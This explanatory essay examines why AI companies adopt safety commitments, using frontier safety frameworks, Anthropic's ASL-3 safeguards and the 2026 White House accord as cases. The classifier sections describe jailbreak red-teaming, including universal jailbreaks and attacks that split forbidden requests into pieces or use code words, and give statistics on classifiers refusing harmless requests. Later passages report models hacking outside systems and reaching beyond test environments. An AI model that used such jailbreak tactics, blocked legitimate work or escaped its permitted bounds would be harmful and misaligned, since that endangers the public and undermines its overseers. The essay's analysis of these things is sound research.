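# Why AI companies adopt safety commitments: risk reduction, strategic signalling and keeping partners engaged

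## AI safety commitments and the three motives for making them

An AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take or avoid some action for the sake of safety. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), have made many such promises. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish their risk policies and, in some circumstances, stop training a model or hold back its release. A commitment is distinct from the safety measure it refers to, such as a test, safeguard or delay, because a company can break its promise or take measures it never promised.

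Most of these promises were voluntary when the companies made them. Keeping them takes money and staff time and sometimes causes months of delay, all of which competitors may avoid. Companies may make them to reduce risk, to win the approval of governments, investors and the public, or to stop a government, a rival or a coalition partner from walking away. The motive matters to anyone who relies on the promises. A company that tests its models only to please officials may stop once those officials leave office, whereas one that fears what its models could do will probably continue.

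### Joint pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the original text. The companies promised to:

- "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with both internal and external testers;
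- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- secure unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

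Some of the commitments are vague, but the one on model weights is fairly concrete. The company must limit access to staff whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats.

The scope of the pledge changed between the two rounds of signing. In July, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing new models that the promises didn't cover. The September text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model.

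In both versions, the companies also intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Officials presented the commitments from the start as a stopgap, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called a "bridge to government action". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the arrangement had no mechanism for monitoring companies and that voluntary measures of this sort carry no penalties. It also scored the signatories, with very uneven results. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the companies' pledges, and the White House obtained a further voluntary agreement in September 2026.

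The pledge that sixteen companies signed in May 2024, at a Seoul summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, is more demanding. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. The companies reaffirmed practices that closely follow the eight White House items. The pledge, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

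On its face, that is a promise to give up a product. How much it binds a company depends on the threshold, which each company sets for itself with input from its home government and other trusted parties "as appropriate". Each company also assesses whether its own model has crossed that threshold. It may change its approach later, as long as it tells the public and explains why.

### Frontier safety frameworks

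The Seoul signatories each agreed to write a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. A few companies already had one. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a first company tried it that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework and twenty had signed the Seoul commitments, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

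The frameworks tie a company's precautions to what its models can do. The company names a capability that would worry it, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches or comes close to the threshold, the company applies stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse, and if those are not ready, it waits until they are. Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

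OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how specific such a document can be. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

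A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, the company wrote that it had no model at that level in any area. By August 2026, it faced the possibility that the promise might apply. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

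Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary everywhere. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers from its signatories. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written around those rules, and kept its older framework for practices that it says go beyond them. Even so, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary. Practices that exceed legal requirements are better evidence of a company's motives than compliance, which reveals little about what the company would do unprompted.

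### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks also cover what happens if a competitor behaves worse. OpenAI's April 2025 version has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to existing danger. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Anthropic has also written clauses about competitors.

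Such a clause may give a company a way out of its commitments, but it also openly acknowledges something the joint pledges leave out, that a company's willingness to accept the burdens of safety can depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once a rival has released a dangerous system without protection. That reason is unrelated to reputation or to fairness between competitors.

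### Three motives

Sincere adoption means taking a measure that the company would take for the risk reduction alone. Strategic signalling means taking a measure to persuade an audience of something about the company, such as that it is responsible or does not need strict regulation. Partner retention means taking a measure because a government, rival or coalition partner would otherwise stop cooperating.

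Signalling and partner retention are easy to confuse because both depend on how other people react. A signal works only if it changes what someone believes about the company, whereas a partner may already know exactly what the company is like and still insist on the safety measure. Suppose two rivals agree to delay a release as long as both do so. Each needs to see only that the other is still waiting, whatever it thinks of the other's character.

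Companies' own explanations tend to mix the motives. In one sentence of the White House text, the signatories accept that red-teaming is essential for making successful products, for public confidence in AI, and for guarding against threats to national security. The first reason is commercial, the second concerns an audience and the third concerns risk, but the text doesn't indicate which would be enough by itself. The statements companies issued at Seoul are no easier to sort by motive. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic called his company "safety-focused", and Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke of keeping pace with both science and "societal expectations". Company representatives have every reason to make such claims in public, and would probably make much the same ones whichever motive was at work.

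### A decision rule

A simple rule gives the three motives different consequences. Let R be the value that the company places on the risk reduction, P what it gains from other people's reactions, and C the cost of the measure. The company adopts the measure when

R + P ≥ C.

Adoption is sincere if the value of risk reduction to the company (R) is at least the cost of the commitment (C). It depends on others if R is less than C but R + P is at least C, where P is the value to the company of how others respond. P covers both signalling and partner retention, so it includes a regulator's goodwill, an investor's confidence, a rival's continued restraint and any fine the company avoids by complying.

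C is best read as a net cost, after subtracting any ordinary business benefit. For example, the White House text describes unreleased model weights as "core intellectual property", and a company has reason to guard its most valuable asset even if it doesn't worry about misuse and nobody is watching. C may be close to zero for a measure like this, in which case taking the measure is hardly any evidence about R or P.

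Suppose a company would lose 10 by adopting a safety measure, perhaps a delay of some months for extra testing. It values the risk reduction at 4 and would gain 8 from a partner that will cooperate only if it waits. The total benefit of 12 exceeds the loss, so the company waits. If the partner then leaves, P drops to zero and the company abandons the measure, because the remaining benefit of 4 is less than the loss of 10. A second company that faces the same loss but values the risk reduction at 11 would keep waiting even after the partner left.

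As long as the partner stays, the two companies act the same way, so an outsider who watches only their conduct cannot tell them apart. The second company may also collect the partner's 8, and may well advertise its caution to do so. This does not make it insincere, because sincerity here depends on whether the company would have taken the same measure without the reward.

The first company may also drop the measure without the partner leaving completely. With R at 4, it needs at least 6 from others to keep the measure. If the value of the partner's cooperation falls from 8 to 7, the company keeps the measure, but if it falls to 5, the company drops it. A policy can therefore look stable for a long time while support for it shrinks, then disappear after a seemingly minor change.

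All of these numbers are invented, and the rule is meant to help interpret the evidence, not to provide an estimate. Outsiders cannot measure R, P and C in a common unit. The values also differ between safety measures, so a company may be sincere about testing its models for biological weapons risks and strategic about watermarks.

A partner's departure can also be a misleading test of motives, as OpenAI's clause on marginal risk shows. The example assumes that R stays the same when the partner leaves. That is reasonable if the partner is a government that has lost interest, since the model is as dangerous as before. But if the partner is a rival that has just released an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, R may fall as well, because people whom the company's safeguards would have stopped can now use the rival's model. If the second company's R drops from 11 to 7, that company also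 abandons the measure, although it had adopted the measure sincerely. A reversal that follows a rival's release is therefore weaker evidence of strategic motives than one that follows a change of government.

### Whose motive, and whose interest

"The company's motive" is shorthand, since a company is a group of people who want different things. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A researcher on the advisory group may care mostly about the danger, an executive about the launch date, and a lobbyist about the next hearing. A measure can pass because each of them supports it for a different reason. R is then the weight the decision-makers give the danger, and it can change when one of them resigns, even if the written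 policy doesn't.

Official statements also need to be read with caution. At Seoul, the people who spoke for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind were heads of global affairs, policy or legal departments. That is normal for a press release, but their job is to handle relations with governments and the public, so their statements are poor evidence of what the engineers or the board had in mind.

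A company also has selfish reasons to avoid a disaster. Its staff could be among the victims, lawsuits could ruin it, and its own systems could be attacked. OpenAI, for example, lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a model with Critical cyber capability. Avoiding these harms counts towards R, because the company benefits only if the danger really falls. A firm that cared only about its own survival would therefore still be a sincere adopter of any measure that protected it well enough to be worthwhile.

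One way to decide whether a benefit belongs in R or P is to ask whether the company would still receive it if it took the measure in secret. A safeguard can stop an attack and protect the company from being sued afterwards whether or not anyone else has heard of it, so those benefits belong in R. A regulator's approval, or a rival's agreement to hold back in return, belongs in P because it depends on someone outside the company knowing about the measure.

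## The view that firms commit in order to reduce risk

A company could take safety measures without promising anything, get the same protection, and stay free to change its mind. Anyone who thinks firms commit in order to reduce risk has to explain what the promise adds. The main explanation is that a public promise changes how the company's staff behave.

Anthropic (2026) gave risk reduction as a reason for its commitments when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the frontier safety framework it first published in September 2023. The company had hoped the policy would act as an "internal forcing function", a rule that pushes people to get difficult work done. Under the original policy, Anthropic could not launch a sufficiently dangerous model until certain safeguards were ready, so everyone who wanted the launch had a reason to want the safeguards too.

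On this view, a promise can reduce risk even if the company could break it. Suppose a company wants to make it hard to trick its model into helping with a weapon. Researchers must build a filter, and engineers must add it without slowing the product down. Sales staff must deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks, and cloud companies that resell the model must run the same filter. These people answer to different managers and disagree about how dangerous the model is, so if the filter is only one team's priority, any of the others can neglect it. Once the company has announced the goal, staff know that leadership backs it. An employee who endangers it can expect objections from colleagues and perhaps a worse performance review, and the company will be embarrassed if it misses a standard it has publicly tied to safety.

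Leaders who worry about the danger can use a public promise to overcome delay inside their own company, since breaking it would be embarrassing. People who want to quit smoking tell their friends for the same reason. This resembles signalling because it depends on an audience, but the leaders want to reduce risk (R in the decision rule), and the promise makes it more likely that a large organisation will follow through.

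Anthropic also wanted rivals to copy the policy in a "race to the top", and hoped evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind similarly say their own frameworks are meant to identify capabilities that could cause severe harm and have protections ready in time. Anthropic counts their adoption of frameworks as a success for its policy. That may be partly right, but METR was promoting the same idea, so it is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves.

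### What the ASL-3 standard required

The best-documented forcing function is Anthropic's set of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. One threshold that triggered them was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A model above that threshold needed stronger protection against theft and against misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the seven requirements for preventing misuse. The company had to:

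- make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways in which someone could misuse the model catastrophically;
- build several layers of defence;
- show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help;
- find and fix breaches quickly;
- decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable, and monitor for it;
- set criteria for giving trusted users a less restricted model;
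- meet the same standard when other companies hosted the model.

These requirements were demanding, but they left a lot for Anthropic itself to interpret. The overall target, to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, had no number attached. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) took this to mean placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, for example as a demand to block every path, but rejected that reading partly because the burden would be disproportionate.

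Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had fallen short of that threshold but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better, and some outside testers told the company that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

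Anthropic explained in its announcement that the policy required stronger safeguards even when the company had merely failed to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The activation was therefore less optional than the company's word for it, "precaution", suggests. The policy looks most like a working forcing function here, because without it, staff who wanted the safeguards might have had to prove that the model was dangerous, which nobody could have done. Even nine months later, after supporting a long laboratory trial, Anthropic had no strong case that the biological risk was either high or low.

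### Building the classifiers

When Anthropic first wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a subject. The company considered universal jailbreaks the greatest danger because a novice would probably need dozens of detailed, reliable answers over weeks or months to make a weapon.

Its main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built them. Researchers wrote rules about what to allow and what to block, then used a language model to generate examples of both, translated and disguised in many ways. They trained one classifier on these examples to check what the user types, and another to check the answer as the model writes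 it and stop it partway through if necessary. A footnote attributes the work to Anthropic's commitments under its policy, which supports the claim that the promise directed research rather than just describing it afterwards.

The prototype classifiers refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An improved version needed 23.7% more computing than an unguarded model and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about one conversation in 260. If a company spent $1 billion a year running its models and guarded all of them this way, the extra computing alone would cost $237 million a year.

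Averages like these also don't show how unevenly the burden falls on users. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop newly discovered attacks, and false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Biologists would notice this increase much more than most customers. Anthropic limited the burden by aiming the first deployed classifiers only at biological weapons and by exempting some users it had vetted.

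The overhead later fell sharply. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a newer design needs about 1% extra computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. A lightweight first check, which reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing.

Sharma and colleagues had said that the first generation was practical to deploy, but a year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Several people worked on both papers. Each team had a reason to describe the costs as it did, the first to show that the method was ready and the second to show how much it had improved. The later description makes the 2025 activation look like a bigger sacrifice.

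### How well the safeguards resisted attack

The early tests were impressive but didn't show that the system was unbreakable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a newer version of its classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system withstood these attempts for five days, after which four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. On a separate automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

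None of these tests used the exact system that Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and the company warned that this might make them weaker. It also expected a highly effective public jailbreak to exist on up to 10–20% of days. It judged this acceptable because it expected to notice and fix such attacks quickly.

Later testing, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design. Some attackers split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, while others had the model answer in code words. These tricks often made the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science, one cut its accuracy from 74% to 49% and another cut it to 32%. Testers found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the newest design, and no universal jailbreak. However,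 experts working outside the bounty programme had broken an intermediate version with the help of automated tools.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides an outside check. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two leading models released six months apart, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI didn't name the companies, so the result can't confirm Anthropic's figures, but it does show that at least one developer made real progress on the same problem over roughly the same period.

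### Where the forcing function was weaker

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights, and its record on this is more mixed. The company introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems and a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. It had expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security, and 5.2% worked in security or related roles when ASL-3 was activated.

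About a week before the activation, Anthropic narrowed what the security standard covered. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the amended text excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees who can request access to systems that handle the weights. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from the day of the activation, cited the company's conduct as evidence that it was weakening its promises.

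A sincere company might still make that change. Protecting the weights from staff who need them for their work is much harder than protecting them from outsiders, and the effort might do more good elsewhere. But the timing is awkward, because a forcing function is supposed to change the company's behaviour before the deadline, and here the company changed the requirement instead. Advocates of such policies now say that the goals should be ambitious but achievable. That is sensible advice for motivating staff, but it means the method works best where the company is already fairly confident of succeeding.

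High thresholds can also distort judgement. If declaring a model dangerous would force a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model is safe. Harsher consequences put more pressure on the people who run the tests.

### Precaution at OpenAI

OpenAI has acted on similar reasoning. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology and chemistry, and so released it with stronger safeguards. This was a precaution, as OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

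This makes it harder to explain the ASL-3 case by Anthropic's culture alone. Two competing companies faced uncertain evidence about biological weapons, and both accepted the drawbacks of acting early. However, OpenAI acted two months after Anthropic, when releasing a similar system without such safeguards would have invited an unflattering comparison.

Similar policies haven't produced equal protection across the industry. AISI found that robustness varies widely. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's explanation that the difference is "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" goes into defences. A written framework is evidently not enough to make a company put in that effort. The company probably also needs staff who take the danger seriously and have enough influence to use the policy against competing priorities.

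### Safety as self-preservation

A company's selfish reasons to avoid a disaster may be enough to justify a safeguard. Let L be what the company would lose if its model helped someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and Δp the amount by which the safeguard reduces the probability of such an attack each year. The safeguard pays for itself if

Δp × L ≥ C.

A hypothetical company worth $300 billion would lose everything in a disaster. If a safeguard costs $237 million a year, as in the computing example above, the company gains if it lowers the annual chance of disaster by at least 0.079 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,270. The newer design costs roughly $10 million, so a reduction of 1 in 30,000 is enough. Cheaper safeguards are therefore much easier to justify on commercial grounds alone.

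This version of the view has a limit, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the same attack would cost the public $3 trillion, the $237 million safeguard would be worthwhile for society at a tenth of the risk reduction that the company needs. If the actual reduction fell between those two thresholds, a company that cared only about its survival would skip the safeguard even though the public would want it. Such a company might also discount disasters that investigators would struggle to trace back to its model. Self-preservation can explain why a firm installs a good filter, but it is a weaker reason to give up a very profitable model over a small chance of catastrophe.

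### Testing the insiders' account

Most of the evidence about motive comes from people who work for the companies. Anthropic maintains that its policy "did incentivize" it to develop stronger safeguards. Its staff are in the best position to know, but they also have reason to defend a policy they wrote and advertised. Their claim depends on what would have happened without the policy, which nobody could observe. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, who might have built the safeguards anyway.

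The technical record supports this view more persuasively than the statements of purpose do. Anthropic spent money on the classifiers, tolerated complaints from some legitimate users and published the attacks that worked. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, it widened the classifiers' safety margin, knowing that this would block more harmless requests. A company interested only in appearances could have used a weaker filter and said less about its failures.

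But the same measures can also appeal to business customers who want a supplier that is less likely to cause a scandal, and they may persuade regulators to go easier on a company that seems to have the problem under control. The public challenge tested the classifiers and also attracted nearly 14,000 users and plenty of attention. The ASL-3 record is what one would expect if Anthropic cared about biological weapons, but it doesn't show whether the company would have taken the same measures in secret.

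Advocates of the forcing-function argument expect a promise to have little effect if the company doesn't care about safety and made it only to look good. They expect the company to drop the promise as soon as it would clearly constrain its actions. The decision rule gives the same result when R is close to zero.

A sincere company may also drop a promise if it concludes that keeping it would no longer reduce much risk. Anthropic's defenders gave this kind of reason when the company removed its pause pledge in February 2026. A company's preparations are better evidence of its sincerity, because an insincere company has little reason to spend heavily on preparing to keep a promise it expects to abandon. Anthropic did prepare for ASL-3, but it described the costs as "reasonable" and doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone.

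## The view that firms commit to influence governments, the public and investors

Many critics of AI companies think the main purpose of safety promises is to impress the people who hear them. This view allows that the safeguards may be real, since a company may build a filter that works and still have paid for it mainly to reassure Congress.

Older research on other industries describes several ways such a promise can benefit a company. It may prevent a stricter law, make the company look responsible without changing how it works, or help bring about rules that hurt its competitors.

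### Pre-empting stricter law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how companies use voluntary measures to prevent legislation. In this model, people who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, and they will do this only if the law would improve on current practice by enough to justify the expense. Companies can therefore discourage the campaign by giving its supporters part of what they want.

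Let B be the value of the law to its supporters, K the cost of campaigning for it, and s the value to them of what companies do voluntarily. If a campaign is certain to succeed, it is worthwhile only when B − s is greater than K. Companies can prevent it by offering

s ≥ B − K.

Suppose a safety law would be worth 60 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 25. If companies do nothing, the public gains 35 by campaigning, so it campaigns. If companies volunteer measures worth 35 to the public, the law would add only 25, which just covers the cost of campaigning, so the public has no reason to do it. The law would have cost the industry 100. The voluntary measures might cost 30, because companies can pick the cheapest ones. The industry would then save 70, even if it places no value on reducing risk.

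The public gets 35 instead of 60, but it avoids spending 25 on politics, so it is no worse off. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which everyone gains from this kind of self-regulation once the cost of politics is included. A promise can therefore benefit the public even if the company's motive is purely strategic.

If a scandal makes it easier to organise and K falls to 10, companies must offer 50. If a government hostile to regulation raises K to 50, they need to offer only 10. Promises should therefore grow when a law becomes more likely and shrink when the threat fades. Researchers have tested this prediction on chemical and power companies.

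### Symbolic adoption

The pre-emption example assumes that the public knows what the voluntary measures are worth. If the public can't tell, companies can offer measures that only look valuable.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) how this can happen without anyone planning a fraud. Organisations adopt the departments, job titles and procedures that society expects because doing so brings legitimacy and resources. These procedures often interfere with the actual work, so managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". Managers leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

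An AI company could influence governments, the public and investors by publishing a risk policy and hiring a safety team whose findings never affect a launch date. The team might believe in its work, and the executives might sincerely think that a responsible company should have such a team. An outsider who read only the policy would overestimate how much protection it provides.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a New York Times report which found that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is some evidence of decoupling, but executives can also ignore a warning because they misjudge it, even in a company that takes its policy seriously. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a counterexample to decoupling, because a written standard changed what engineers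 built and which questions customers could ask.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also profit from a rule that makes its own work more expensive, if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in a 1983 article of that name. Suppose a law requires every developer to employ an audit team that costs $15 million a year. A large company that already has such a team pays nothing extra, while a competitor with revenue of $100 million must spend 15% of it on one. The large company may then win some of the competitor's customers.

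Here the company wants a law, whereas a company trying to pre-empt regulation wants to avoid one. The same company can pursue both aims by supporting rules that require what it already does and opposing any that go further.

This argument is weaker for AI, because legislators often exempt small developers. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A law like that could harm large rivals that have spent less on safety more than it could harm start-ups. Rules aimed at open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could also help companies that keep their models private.

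### The critics and the companies' replies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". According to Daily Sabah, he believes the company wants regulation to sideline competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Sacks has interests of his own, as a technology investor and an ally of a president who opposes new AI rules.

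Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to influence investors and the public. In June 2026, after both companies had raised the idea of an internationally coordinated slowdown, he said that this "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash. Both had announced preliminary filings that month for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. Anthropic's proposal applied only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon, so the proposal was unlikely to hurt the company in the near future.

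The criticism grew in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports several explanations. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought the companies were trying to attract investors and preparing for a change in the political climate after the midterm elections. He argued that they could present themselves as the safest bet to secure capital and deals for computing power, which smaller competitors would then struggle to get. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought talk of human extinction distracted from present harms, such as the military use of AI.

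Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, came closest to the theory of pre-emption when he said the companies' warnings were a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. Unlike Sacks, he thinks the danger is real and the companies are doing too little. The two men agree that the companies have a hidden motive, but they would want opposite things from the government.

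Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but warned against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". He based the warning on their commercial position, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums and have little to stop customers from leaving for cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. A September report from Mozilla put those models only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious", though she too thinks the companies have some real safety concerns.

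Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This reasonably answers the complaint about timing, because the calls began long before the planned share sale. It doesn't answer Sacks, since a company could have wanted to burden its rivals all along. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence than a speech because it gives competitors time they can exploit. But Bourgeois also said that people "want to know AI is being developed safely", which is a reason to influence an audience.

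The companies may have spoken up in the summer of 2026 because they were preparing to sell shares, or because they were worried after their models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's leaked prospectus does little to show which explanation is right. Basu reports that it laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks, so the warning may be a legal precaution.

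Sam Altman's announcement that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" is harder to dismiss as marketing for the listing. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay may not have been much of a sacrifice.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House also calls its Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces most of the text, which fits on one page. Each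 company undertakes to:

- run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and fix any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
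- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee these teams, receive their reports and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The point about hacking responded to recent events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment.

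Critics complained that the companies had promised what they were already doing. AI Central, an opinion blog, claims that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the agreement required less than any of them had publicly demanded that month. The first claim is probably too strong. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that many developers have internal safety teams, and OpenAI's framework already had a board committee overseeing safety decisions. But the agreement calls for an outsider to examine the company's own controls, which may be new for some signatories. This is closer to a financial audit than to the external testing that companies usually commission, which examines a model, for instance to see whether it can help a novice make a weapon.

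The four undertakings contain no capability threshold and no promise to stop training or withhold a release. The companies that signed at Seoul in 2024 had accepted both. Under the undertakings, a company chooses its own auditor and doesn't have to publish the findings or send them to the government. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that the field has no universal standards for testing safety, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same controls are good enough.

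The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) likes the agreement's flexibility but asks who decides whether controls are "robust" and what sanctions a company would face for falling short. Cato, a libertarian think tank, counts it as an advantage that the agreement may quell some of the concerns behind calls for more regulation. That is pre-emption, recommended by someone who thinks the result would be good for the public. (A regulator might also be able to punish a company for breaking its public promise.)

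According to the agreement, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". AI Central sees this as the main benefit for the signatories, because they would have written the rules and complied with them before they took effect, while smaller developers would have to pay for new teams and auditors. Cato has a similar worry about companies that had no part in the discussions. But a law would also bind the signatories, who could no longer drop the measures when convenient.

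The agreement's openly stated purposes include influencing an audience. It describes companies as responsible for developing their technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Huang similarly said at the White House that safety "is how trust is earned". These statements don't show that the signatories lack other reasons.

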